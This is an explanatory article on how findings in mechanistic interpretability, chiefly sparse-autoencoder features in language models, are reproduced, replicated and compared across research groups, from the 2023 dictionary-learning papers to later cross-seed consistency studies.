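# Independent replication and convergence of interpretability findings across research groups

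## What is being replicated, and what counts as a replication

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a neural network does from the numbers inside it. They publish claims that a particular direction inside a model stands for a concept, or that a particular component causes a behaviour. Such a claim often rests at first on one team's work with one model. Whether a second team has confirmed it depends on what the first team claimed and how much of the first team's work the second team reused.

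### Activations, features and superposition

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, each layer has an attention part, which carries information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Both add their output to the vector, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The model's activations are the numbers it computes for a given text, while its weights are numbers set during training that stay the same for every text.

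Where a team reads a model's activations partly determines what it can find. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes the residual stream as a mixed running state and the output of an MLP as one update to that state. Two teams can therefore work on the same layer of the same model and still study different objects, if one reads the residual stream and the other reads the MLP output.

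Individual neurons, each a single entry of an MLP's activations, are often hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) found one neuron in a very small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Many researchers therefore look for features instead. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and researchers usually take it to be a direction in activation space. The standard illustration comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands close to "queen". When several features are present, the activation vector is the sum of their directions, each weighted by how strongly the feature is present.

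A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to each other, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. In superposition, a network uses these extra directions to represent more features than it has dimensions. Because the directions are not exactly at right angles, the features interfere, and an active feature makes others look slightly active too. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this in tiny networks that had to compress artificial features into a few dimensions and then recover them. With five features and two dimensions, a network whose features were present most of the time kept only the two most important. When the features were rare, the network stored more of them, since rare features seldom occur together and so seldom interfere. ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero, filtered out some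 of the remaining interference. Elhage and colleagues said they did not know how much of this carries over to real networks.

### Sparse autoencoders and the other tools

If superposition does occur in language models, researchers need a way to pull the features apart. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that a team trains on the activations of a larger one for this purpose. Call an activation vector x. An encoder turns x into a list f, usually much longer than x, and a decoder rebuilds x from f:

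f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Df + b

W and D are matrices and b and c are offsets, and training sets all four. The entries of f are the latents. Each latent has its own column in D, which is a direction in activation space, and the size of the latent gives how much of that direction goes into the rebuilt vector x̂. Training looks for the values that make the following loss small on average:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

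The squared term is the reconstruction error. The sum is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most latents to zero on any one input. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that a high λ leaves few latents active and loses information, while a low λ gives a faithful copy of x that is harder to interpret. The columns of D need a fixed length because training could otherwise lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every latent and stretching its column to match.

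Bricken and colleagues trained such autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from the 512-neuron MLP of a one-layer transformer. They tried dictionaries (full sets of learned directions) with 512 to 131,072 latents and studied one with 4,096 most closely. The loss has no term for what a latent means or for what the rest of the model does with x. If two teams minimise the same loss and get similar latents, the similarity could in principle come from the loss, which would make it a shared artefact rather than a discovery about the model.

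In the TopK variant of the SAE, the encoder keeps the k largest latents for each input and sets the others to zero, so researchers choose the sparsity directly. Neither kind of SAE comes with names for its latents, so researchers usually collect the texts on which a latent is most active and have a person or another language model describe what these texts share. Many papers call latents "features" before anyone has shown that the model uses them.

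Three other techniques recur in the literature. A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers train on labelled activations to test whether it can predict a property such as the language of the text. In steering, researchers add a direction, called the steering vector, to the activations while the model runs and observe how the output changes. In an ablation, they remove a component or direction from the computation, often by setting it to zero, and measure the effect.

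### Reproduction, replication and convergence

Bricken and colleagues described in detail one latent that responds to Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the model's training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Suppose another team wants to check these findings.

It could attempt a reproduction by asking for the original transformer, SAE, text and code and running everything again to see whether the 81% comes back. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same input data, computational steps, methods, code and conditions of analysis. According to that report, the two sets of numbers should in many cases agree almost to the last bit.

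The team could also attempt a replication by training its own SAE, perhaps on its own transformer, and looking for a latent that fires on Arabic script. The National Academies committee defines replication as getting consistent results across studies that address the same scientific question, each with its own data. In interpretability, the counterpart of new data is a new training run, a new body of text or another model. The results then cannot match exactly, and the committee suggests that the answer may be a degree of replication instead of a pass or a fail.

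Or the team might not use an SAE at all. It could label sentences by script, train a linear probe on a much larger model, remove the direction the probe finds, and see the model's Arabic get worse. If it concludes, like Bricken and colleagues, that language models represent Arabic script as a direction and use it, the two teams have converged.

The committee allowed a replication to come from the same laboratory and to use different methods, and it called results "generalizable" when they hold in other contexts or populations. Here a replication needs a new team that asks the same question with the same kind of method, and convergence means that separate teams reach the same conclusion by different methods or on different models. Bricken and colleagues checked the Arabic latent by training a second transformer with a different seed, the number that fixes the random choices of a training run,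 and then training a new SAE on it. The new latent that best matched the original had a correlation of 0.91 with it over about 41 million tokens. This looks like a replication by the committee's standard, but under the narrower definition it is a good internal check, since the same people chose the architecture, the training text and the definition of a match.

Some authors swap the meanings of "replicability" and "reproducibility". In 2016, for example, the Association for Computing Machinery used "replicability" for work with the original authors' code and data, and "reproducibility" for work that starts from scratch.

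### Observation, causal effect and explanation

Two teams can agree about the Arabic latent at three levels.

They agree on the observation that the latent fires on Arabic script. Bricken and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.74 between the latent's activity and an independent score for how likely the text was to be in that script. Even this simple description is only approximate, because the latent did not fire on the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, where a different latent fired instead. A second dictionary might well split Arabic script among its latents differently.

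At the level of causal effect, they agree that switching the latent off makes the model worse at Arabic. When Bricken and colleagues set it to zero throughout a passage, the model's predictions of Arabic tokens got worse. They also held the latent at its highest observed value while the model continued a list of the numbers from 1 to 10, and judged the altered output consistent with an Arabic script feature. SAE training uses the model's activations but not its output, so a latent could reflect a regularity in the text that the model doesn't use. The ablation is evidence against that.

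At the level of explanation, they agree that the unmodified model uses this feature to compute its predictions of Arabic text. Researchers usually want to know this, and it is much harder to establish. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. If activations at some layer predict refusal, a researcher can claim that refusal is readable there, but not yet that the layer computes it. If changing those activations alters the refusal rate, the researcher can claim an effect under the tested conditions. The result does not identify a unique refusal mechanism or show what would happen under new kinds of attack.

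Lamsiyah and colleagues, following an argument by Makelov and colleagues (2024), give a numerical example of how a successful intervention can mislead. Take a model whose activation has three entries, p, q and r, and whose output is q + r. On input A the entries are (2, 0, 1), and on input B they are (0, 0, 0), so the outputs are 1 and 0. Entry p differs between the inputs but doesn't affect the output. Entry q affects the output but is zero on both inputs, so the difference in output comes from r. Suppose a researcher suspects that the direction (1, 1, 0), a blend of p and q, is responsible, and copies A's component along it into B. The entries for B become (1, 1, 0) and the output rises from 0 to 1, the same as for A. The direction passes the usual test, although r has not changed. Ten teams could repeat the experiment, get the same result, and all be wrong about how the model works. The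 opposite error is also possible. If a model has a second route to the same output, an ablation may show no effect even though the model uses the feature.

When teams study different models, comparing their explanations also requires deciding what would make two mechanisms the same. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five ways they might correspond: what the components do, where in the network they sit, when in training they appear, how they connect to other components, and how they are arranged geometrically. Trott then examined attention heads, the units of a transformer's attention layers, in nine differently seeded versions of each of four small open models. Heads that attend to the preceding token appeared at nearly the same time in all of them, after about 2 billion tokens of training, but their position in the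 network varied considerably more. This would count as a clean replication if the mechanism were defined by its timing, but a mixed one if it were defined by its layer.

### Why replication is cheap and still fails

A biologist who wants to repeat a colleague's recording from a neuron has to find another animal, which has different neurons. The essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) explains why artificial networks are easier to study. A researcher can record every neuron on any number of inputs without noise, read every connection weight, and delete or edit components. Most importantly, anyone with a copy of the weights has the same network. People who studied InceptionV1, an image classifier, could refer to unit 4c:447 and all know it was the car detector.

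Researchers can now delegate replication attempts to AI systems. *Mechanist* (2026) gave three AI research systems only the central claim of each of 16 recent interpretability papers, without the paper or its code, and had them design and run their own tests.

Even replication attempts that take little effort can fail, sometimes for mundane reasons. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) used an automated evaluator to rerun interpretability studies that AI agents had carried out. Missing software packages and mismatched array shapes caused many of the failures. In one study of how a model predicts acronyms, the rerun identified a set of components that overlapped with the original set, but the score for how well they accounted for the model's output was 0.72, compared with 0.66 in the original report. The difference appeared in all three evaluation runs. This falls short of a reproduction,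 though the overlap in components gives the original finding some support.

Closed models are a harder obstacle to reproduction, because outsiders cannot repeat the measurement without the weights. They can only try the same method on an open model, and if that fails, they cannot tell whether the original claim was wrong or the two models differ.

Results also depend on the analyst's choices. For an SAE these include the layer, the dictionary size, the value of λ or k, the training text, and even the seed, which can change some of the latents it learns. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment on artificial data with 128 known features, in which a TopK autoencoder recovered 98.4% of them at k = 20 and 23.4% at k = 50. Interventions are sensitive to such choices too. In another study from their survey, researchers amplified a set of sentiment-related latents in Gemma-2-2B, an open model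 from Google, and measured how well the model then classified film reviews. The score rose 37 points with one wording of the prompt, from 45.3 to 82.5, and 3 points with another, from 86.4 to 89.4. Two teams that used different prompts could therefore have published very different effects.

Teams can also differ, less visibly, in how they handle the SAE's reconstruction error, the part of the activation it fails to rebuild. If a team edits a latent and feeds the decoder's output back into the model, the measured effect combines the edit with the damage from imperfect reconstruction. Adding the reconstruction error back in removes that damage. Papers can use "ablating the latent" for either procedure.

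Labels for latents depend on judgement. Bricken and colleagues found no single metric that satisfied them as a measure of whether an autoencoder was working, so they relied in part on inspecting latents by hand. Automated scoring is faster, but it can still be wrong. Joshi and colleagues note that explanations of latents can score highly even on random structure, and Lamsiyah and colleagues point to work in which one description fitted several unrelated latents. Two teams that each report an "Arabic" latent may therefore have latents that fire on different text, and they can find out only by running both on the same tokens.

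## Two teams publish sparse autoencoders within weeks of each other, 2023

Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* on 4 October 2023. The month before, a smaller team had released a paper that used nearly the same method on different models. Robert Huben, a member of that team, called the coincidence a form of replication. The strength of that replication depends partly on where the method came from, because both teams knew the same earlier report.

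### The interim report of December 2022

In *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022), Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the AI safety company Conjecture tested whether an SAE recovers the features that generated its data. Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so they made artificial activations. They drew random directions to serve as the features, twice as many as the space had dimensions, and built each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few of them. Some features occurred more often than others and some tended to occur together, as they expected of real text. They then trained SAEs on these vectors and compared the learned dictionaries with the original directions.

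For the comparison they used mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS). The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. For a dictionary A with n directions and a dictionary B,

MMCS(A, B) = (1/n) Σ max cos(a, b)

where the sum runs over every direction a in A, and the maximum over every direction b in B. So each direction in A gets the score of its closest match in B, and MMCS is the average score. Taking the maximum is necessary because an SAE can learn the right directions in any order. The measure ignores directions in B that are nobody's best match, which lets researchers compare dictionaries of different sizes. It also misses repetition, since B can hold five copies of one direction without losing anything.

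The method worked on the artificial data, which slightly surprised the team. When the dictionary had as many latents as there were true features, penalty weights from roughly 0.03 to 0.3 gave good recovery. Dictionaries up to eight times larger still recovered almost all of the features.

For real models, Sharkey and colleagues proposed comparing trained dictionaries with each other. They reasoned that a dictionary can be wrong in many ways but right in only one, so two SAEs of different sizes that agree have probably both found the true features. This argument assumes that errors differ from run to run, which isn't true of an artefact that both SAEs share.

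Their own attempt on a language model went badly. They trained SAEs on the MLP activations of a small six-layer transformer, and dictionaries of different sizes often learned quite different directions. They also gave a very tentative estimate of over 100,000 features in a model with a 256-dimensional residual stream. Sharkey later regretted the estimate because many people read too much into it. Sharkey also strongly suspected that the SAEs had not trained for long enough. Early in 2023 the three authors tried a tiny model with a 16-dimensional residual stream. *Minor sparse coding update*, their slides on this work, showed that the real data looked much more like the artificial data.

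### A replication finds a mistake in the loss

In June 2023 Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Riggs repeated the artificial-data experiment with new code, because Conjecture's was proprietary. They then trained a six-layer transformer with a 32-dimensional residual stream and 128 neurons in each MLP, and fitted SAEs to its second-layer MLP activations.

The distribution of maximum similarities had two peaks. One group of latents had almost identical counterparts in a larger dictionary. The other group peaked at similarities of about 0.25 to 0.4, which Huben confirmed with a simulation is what random vectors would give. Random vectors score well above zero because the measure takes the highest similarity from thousands of comparisons. In 128 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.09, and the highest of 4,096 such cosines is about three and a half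 standard deviations above zero, or about 0.3.

An MMCS of 0.6 could mean that every latent has a mediocre match, or that half have an excellent match and half have none. Cunningham and Riggs found something like the second case. Most latents in a 512-latent dictionary had a near-copy in the larger dictionaries. Most latents in a 2,048-latent dictionary had no counterpart in one with 4,096, but many of the unmatched latents never fired, and the number with a close match was still higher than in the 512-latent dictionary.

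They also explained a puzzling pattern in the original plots. Sharkey and colleagues had plotted MMCS for many combinations of dictionary size and penalty weight, with both axes on logarithmic scales. The good settings formed a diagonal band, and the team concluded that larger dictionaries need larger penalties. Cunningham and Riggs got diagonals too, and Huben noticed that they followed a constant ratio of penalty weight to dictionary size. The cause was in the loss. For a dictionary with m latents, the code computed the sparsity penalty as

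(λ/m)(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

so doubling the dictionary halved the pressure on each latent, and the researcher had to double λ to restore it. On logarithmic axes a constant λ/m is a diagonal line. Once the replicators removed the division, the diagonals turned into vertical lines, and the same λ suited a broad range of dictionary sizes. Sharkey later accepted that the division had been a mistake. The number of features in the data stays fixed when the dictionary grows, so the penalty should not weaken.

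Two teams with separate code agreed on the diagonal because both had written the same formula, which makes this a small, clear case of a shared artefact. More runs with that formula would have produced more agreement.

### The two papers of autumn 2023

Cunningham, Riggs and Huben then joined Aidan Ewart on a larger project, which Sharkey supervised. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained SAEs on two open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. (The version in the proceedings of ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference, lists Huben first.)

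*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* scored the latents of its sparse autoencoders (SAEs) automatically. GPT-4 read passages on which a latent fired and wrote a description, then GPT-3.5 used the description to predict how strongly the latent would fire on each token of other passages. The latent's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual values. SAE latents scored higher on average than single dimensions of the residual stream, random directions, and the directions found by principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA), two standard methods for decomposing data. The advantage shrank with depth. By layer 4 of Pythia-70M, SAE latents scored about the same as ICA directions, and in the last layer they scored little better than the alternatives. The scores were also modest in absolute terms. The first five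 latents in layer 1 scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19.

A second experiment tested how latents affect the model's predictions on sentences like "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which the model should continue with "Bob". The team ran Pythia-410M on a version with another name in place of Bob, then copied latents from that run into the original one until the prediction shifted. Shifting the prediction took fewer latents than PCA components. This advantage disappeared when the team trained the dictionary without a sparsity penalty.

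Bricken and colleagues relied more on human judgement. One of the authors scored latents and neurons on a 14-point scale without knowing which was which, and the medians were 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. They also matched every latent with its closest counterpart in an SAE trained on their second transformer. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when they matched neurons in the same way. (Agreement across seeds in large models is a separate matter and less settled.)

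Three days after Anthropic's publication, Huben compared the two projects point by point in *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* (2023). The table follows his comparison and adds some details from the projects' papers.

| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | Residual stream | MLP |
| Language model | Pythia-70M (6 layers) and Pythia-410M (24 layers) | Custom model with 1 layer |
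| Model's training text | 300 billion tokens of the Pile | 100 billion tokens of the Pile |
| SAE training tokens | 10 million | 8 billion |
| Encoder and decoder weights | Tied | Untied |
| Dead latents | Left alone | Resampled during training |
| Automated scoring | GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | Claude 2 |
| Tests of effect on output | Ablation; copying latents between sentences | Ablation; holding a latent at a high value |
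| Further tests | Links between latents in successive layers | Comparison with neurons; predicting which output tokens a latent favours |

Huben gives 10 million as a round figure, but the paper gives 5 to 50 million, depending on the run. The Pile is a large public collection of text.

Weights are tied when the encoder matrix W is the transpose of the decoder matrix D, so that each latent uses one direction both to detect its feature and to rebuild it. Cunningham and colleagues expected the two directions to be nearly the same, and tying them halved the memory needed. Bricken and colleagues found that an SAE learns different directions when its weights are untied. Their dictionary had three latents for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. The three had similar decoder directions, but their encoder directions tilted away from each other, which reduces the interference between them.

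A dead latent is one that never fires. At four points in training, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reset latents that had not fired for 12,500 steps, pointing them at inputs the SAE was reconstructing poorly. This left 168 dead latents out of 4,096. Cunningham and colleagues also tried MLP activations, and in one dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half the latents were active enough to score. This apparent failure to replicate is hard to interpret because Bricken's team also used untied weights and hundreds of times more data, so the comparison can't show which difference was responsible. Untying the weights did help Cunningham's team keep more latents alive.

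The two teams' measures of accuracy are not comparable. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the layer 2 activations of Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstruction, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is the exponential of the prediction loss, so the loss rose by ln(40/25), about 0.47. Bricken and colleagues report that their main SAE recovered 79% of the loss, which means that using its reconstruction raised the loss by 21% as much as setting the whole MLP to zero. Expressing the Pythia result as a percentage of loss recovered would require the same zeroing experiment on Pythia.

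Two conclusions hold in both projects. First, SAE latents were easier to interpret than the model's own neurons or dimensions, whether the SAE was trained on the residual stream or the MLP, and whether or not its weights were tied. Second, ablating selected latents changed the output in the way their labels suggest. Cunningham's team found a latent that fires on apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowered the probability the model gave to a following "s". Similarly, removing the Arabic latent hurt predictions of Arabic.

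Neither project supports the stronger claim that an SAE finds the one correct list of a model's features. When Cunningham and colleagues varied the sparsity penalty, accuracy fell smoothly as sparsity rose. The curve had no bend to mark a right setting, which they took as some evidence that no single correct decomposition exists. Bricken and colleagues found that latents split as the dictionary grew, with one base64 latent in a dictionary of 512, three in a dictionary of 4,096 and many more in one of 16,384. They still conjectured that an ideal set of features might underlie this splitting.

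The projects were also less independent than their dates suggest. Sharkey supervised one, and Trenton Bricken, the first author of the other, had commented on the interim report before it came out. Bricken and colleagues credit Sharkey's team with focusing on SAEs while Anthropic was still exploring several approaches. Both teams minimised the same kind of loss and studied models trained on the Pile. Their agreement is therefore good evidence that the result doesn't depend on the layer type or the training recipe, but weaker evidence for anything that the loss or the text could produce alone.

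### Nanda's open replication

Anthropic invited Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside the company, to comment on the paper, and he replicated it. In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, Nanda (2023) used an open one-layer model with 2,048 neurons, trained on web text and Python code instead of the Pile. He trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on 2 billion tokens in about 12 hours on a single graphics card, and released the code and weights.

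The SAE recovered 92% of the loss by Anthropic's measure, which uses zeroing the MLP as its baseline. That baseline is harsh, and Nanda found that replacing the MLP's activations with their average already recovers 25%. He then looked at the first eight latents outside a group of very rare ones, and six seemed interpretable. One fired on headlines and title case, another on phrases like "and I". This agrees with Anthropic's result, but with a sample of eight, the true share of interpretable latents could be anything from about a third to nearly all. About 92% of the latents outside the very rare group drew on many neurons at once, which fits Cunningham and Riggs's earlier finding that their latents were not concentrated on a few neurons.

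The replication differed from the original in its share of rare latents. About 60% of Nanda's latents fired on fewer than 1 in 10,000 tokens. Bricken and colleagues had a similar cluster, but it contained only 7% of their latents, and another 4% were dead. Part of the gap may come from Anthropic's stricter cutoff of 1 in a million. Nanda also reset silent latents to fresh random weights, a simpler procedure than Anthropic's, and he suspected that this mattered.

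He also disclosed a bug. The columns of D should have length 1. His code removed the part of each update that would change their length but never reset it to 1, so the lengths drifted. He warned that this might have affected his other results.

The strangest finding was that the rare latents nearly all had the same encoder direction. For 97.5% of them, the encoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the group's average, while their decoder directions varied widely. A second SAE trained with a different seed produced nearly the same average encoder direction, with a similarity of 0.96. Nanda couldn't work out what the direction meant, but its appearance with both seeds suggested to him that it reflected something real about the model.

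A commenter on his post proposed another explanation, that these latents are useless and gradually dying. Whenever one fires, the sparsity penalty pushes it to fire less. The encoder direction w that fires least minimises the average of ReLU(w·x + b), which geometrically means finding a plane with almost all of the activations on one side. That plane depends on the activations and hardly at all on the seed, so every dying latent would drift towards the same encoder direction in every run. The drift would slow down because a latent only learns when it fires, leaving many latents rare but not quite dead. The decoder directions have no such common target. When Nanda prevented the latents from using the shared direction, a new cluster formed around a different one, which is consistent with the explanation because more than one plane could have almost all of the activations on one side.

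Nanda found the argument persuasive. It also fits the observation by Bricken and colleagues that longer training kills more of their rare latents, and their view that the cluster is an artefact of SAE training. But if these latents were dying, they should have become steadily rarer, and in Nanda's own training logs they became more common from about 1.6 billion tokens onwards. The commenter suggested tracking a few of them through training without resetting them, which would test the explanation directly. If the explanation is right, the similarity of 0.96 across seeds came from the training objective acting on similar data, and anyone who assumed that results agree only when they are right would have mistaken it for a discovery.

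### Autoencoders trained on random networks

In January 2025, Heap and colleagues published *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing, and still got latents that looked interpretable. Standard measures of SAE quality were broadly similar for random and trained transformers across model sizes and layers. If such measures don't distinguish a trained model from a random one, good scores from two teams don't show that either found something the model learned.

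Each token enters a transformer as its own fixed vector, and random layers scramble these vectors without erasing the differences between them. The activations therefore still carry the token's identity and some of the text's patterns, which an SAE can pick up.

Bricken and colleagues had run a version of this control in 2023. They shuffled the entries within each weight matrix of their transformer, trained an SAE on the result, and found that the automated scores were higher for the shuffled model than for the real one. This was because the shuffled model gave many latents that fire on a single token, such as "span" or "nature", which are very easy to describe and predict. Among the remaining latents, those from the trained model scored higher. Those from the shuffled model scored about as badly as ordinary neurons, and the team could not find sensible interpretations for most of these latents.

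One possible reply to Heap and colleagues is that an average score can hide differences in what the latents represent. An SAE on a random network mostly finds tokens, while one on a trained network also finds tokens in particular contexts, such as "the" in mathematical prose. The evidence comes from a one-layer model and would be stronger with the same breakdown for larger models.

Another reply is based on the latents' effects on the output. Bricken and colleagues asked Claude to judge from a latent's description which tokens the latent should make more likely. Claude's median accuracy was 74% for the trained model and 50%, or chance, for the shuffled one. Human scoring also favoured the trained model, partly because the scale gave points for sensible effects on the output. A shuffled network can hardly do better than chance on such a test, since its output is meaningless. The 74% is good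 evidence that the trained model uses these directions, but it doesn't show that the SAE divides the activations into the same units as the model does.

The control weakens the two 2023 papers' conclusion about interpretability more than their conclusion about effects. Cunningham and colleagues compared their SAE with PCA, ICA and random directions, but only within trained models. Their scores show that an SAE picks more describable directions than these methods do, but not how much of that comes from the text. The Alice and Bob experiment is harder to dismiss because it measured how the latents change a prediction that the model had to learn to make.

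## Whether two sparse autoencoders find the same features

The two teams in 2023 used different models, layers and training recipes, so it was unclear how closely their dictionaries should match. Training an SAE twice on the same activations, changing only the random seed, gives a reference point. If those two dictionaries differ, separate teams using that recipe should expect their dictionaries to differ at least as much.

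### The same recipe with another seed

Paulo and Belrose (2026) ran this comparison in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* and first released the results in January 2025. They trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M, using the first 8 billion tokens of the Pile. They used the same text in the same order for every SAE, so only the starting weights differed.

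Conjecture's interim report used mean maximum cosine similarity, which lets several latents pick the same partner. Paulo and Belrose instead used one-to-one matching, which gives each latent in one dictionary its own partner in the other and chooses the pairs that maximize total similarity. The Hungarian algorithm finds this matching without trying every possible pairing, and many authors call the result a Hungarian matching.

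They computed one matching from the decoder directions and another from the encoder directions. A latent counted as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. By this rule, the two Pythia SAEs shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with about 131,000 latents on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, a much larger open model from Meta, shared 30%.

The shared fraction hardly changed when Paulo and Belrose dropped the one-to-one rule and let each latent take its closest match, so the rule doesn't explain the low figures. Adding more runs raised the fraction only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

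Many unshared latents still looked meaningful. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given this description could tell active from inactive examples 86.5% of the time. The latent matched to it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and fired on characters inside longer words. Latents that recurred in more runs had better descriptions on average, but a team that trains one SAE will miss some interpretable latents that another team finds.

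The overlap also depended on the training setup. It fell when Paulo and Belrose enlarged the dictionary or raised k, and it rose with longer training. ReLU SAEs with the usual sparsity penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. Earlier work on GPT-2, an older open model from OpenAI, had found more than 90% of latents in both runs, and its use of ReLU SAEs with smaller dictionaries helps explain this. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the share of latents that matched across seeds fell from 91.8% in a dictionary of 512 to 87.0% in one of 4,096 and 54.5% in one of 32,768, although the largest SAE also had twice as many active latents per input.

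Agreement between SAEs from two independent teams would probably be lower than these figures, because the teams would not train on the same text in the same order. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) also kept the order fixed in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, and think this probably made their latents easier to match. A shared seed can also inflate agreement. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection, started from the same seed. They suspect this explains why another team was able to match latents between adjacent layers of Gemma 2.

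### Why one team reports 0.80 and another 30%

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, reached a more optimistic result. They propose the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC), which is the average similarity after one-to-one matching. For dictionaries A and B with n latents each,

PW-MCC(A, B) = (1/n) max Σ |cos(a, b)|

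where the sum runs over the pairs in a matching and the maximum over all one-to-one matchings. The absolute value means that two exactly opposite directions count as a perfect match. TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M scored about 0.80.

A small example shows how this relates to a share of matched latents. Suppose two dictionaries have three latents each, with these cosine similarities:

| | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
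|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| a₂ | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| a₃ | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.30 |

Both a₂ and a₃ are most similar to b₂. If both can be matched to it, the average similarity is (0.95 + 0.80 + 0.75)/3, or 0.83. One-to-one matching allows only one of them to be matched to b₂. Matching a₂ with b₂ and a₃ with b₃ gives a total of 0.80 + 0.30 = 1.10. Matching a₂ with b₃ and a₃ with b₂ gives 0.60 + 0.75 = 1.35, so the algorithm selects this pairing, even though a₂ is not matched with its most similar feature. The PW-MCC is then (0.95 + 0.60 + 0.75)/3, or 0.77.

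With a threshold of 0.7, two of the three latents (67%) are shared. If the similarity of a₃ and b₂ were 0.69 instead of 0.75, the PW-MCC would fall only from 0.77 to 0.75, but the share would drop to 33%. A PW-MCC of 0.80 and a share of 30% therefore measure different quantities.

The choice of statistic is only part of the explanation, however, because the SAEs themselves differed.

| | Paulo and Belrose | Song and colleagues |
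|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M activations | Output of sixth MLP | Residual stream, layer 8 |
| Latents | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Training tokens | 8 billion | 500 million |
| Choice of settings | Fixed, then varied one at a time | Sweep, keeping the highest PW-MCC |
| Result | 42% shared | PW-MCC of about 0.80 |

In Paulo and Belrose's Pythia SAEs, latents on which the encoder and decoder matchings agreed had an average similarity of 0.72, and the others averaged 0.33. The average over the whole dictionary must therefore be between 0.33 and 0.72, below the 0.80 for Song and colleagues' SAEs, where 83% of the matched pairs had a similarity above 0.58. Song and colleagues' dictionaries really did agree more. Their smaller size probably helped, and so did choosing the settings that gave the most agreement. Their shorter training should have reduced agreement, since Paulo and Belrose found that overlap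 grows with training. The 30% figure comes from a much larger model and a dictionary eight times the size of Song and colleagues'.

The papers also differ on which kind of SAE is more consistent. Song and colleagues got their highest scores from TopK SAEs, and they give a theoretical argument for this. If two SAEs both reconstruct sufficiently varied data perfectly, and in each one no two different combinations of k latents can produce the same vector, then their dictionaries must be identical apart from the order and scale of the latents. In a test with 16 artificial features in 8 dimensions, three of them active at a time, TopK SAEs with k = 3 recovered the true directions with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for ReLU SAEs. For a real language model, nobody knows the right k or can check that the data are varied enough, so the theorem does not guarantee that two SAEs will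 find the same features.

On Pythia, Song and colleagues' ReLU SAEs had many latents that rarely fired and matched poorly, which lowered the average similarity. Rare latents also matched poorly in their TopK SAE, where the average similarity across runs was 0.51 for the rarest group and 0.96 for the most frequent. But a later study of GPT-2 also found, as Paulo and Belrose had, that ReLU is more stable than TopK, so the ranking seems to depend on the training recipe and on how a measure treats rare latents.

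### What recurs when a latent does not

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and k = 64. For every latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that latent's own. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About 52% of the latents were stable and 10% unstable. For a ReLU SAE with similar sparsity, 81% were stable and fewer than 1% unstable, but it explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK.

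Gerasimov and colleagues then switched off random sets of latents to see how much they matter. Because unstable latents fire less often, the team removed four of them for every stable one. Removing the unstable latents still damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less. Descriptions of unstable latents also mentioned substrings more than three times as often as descriptions of stable latents, which more often mentioned phrases.

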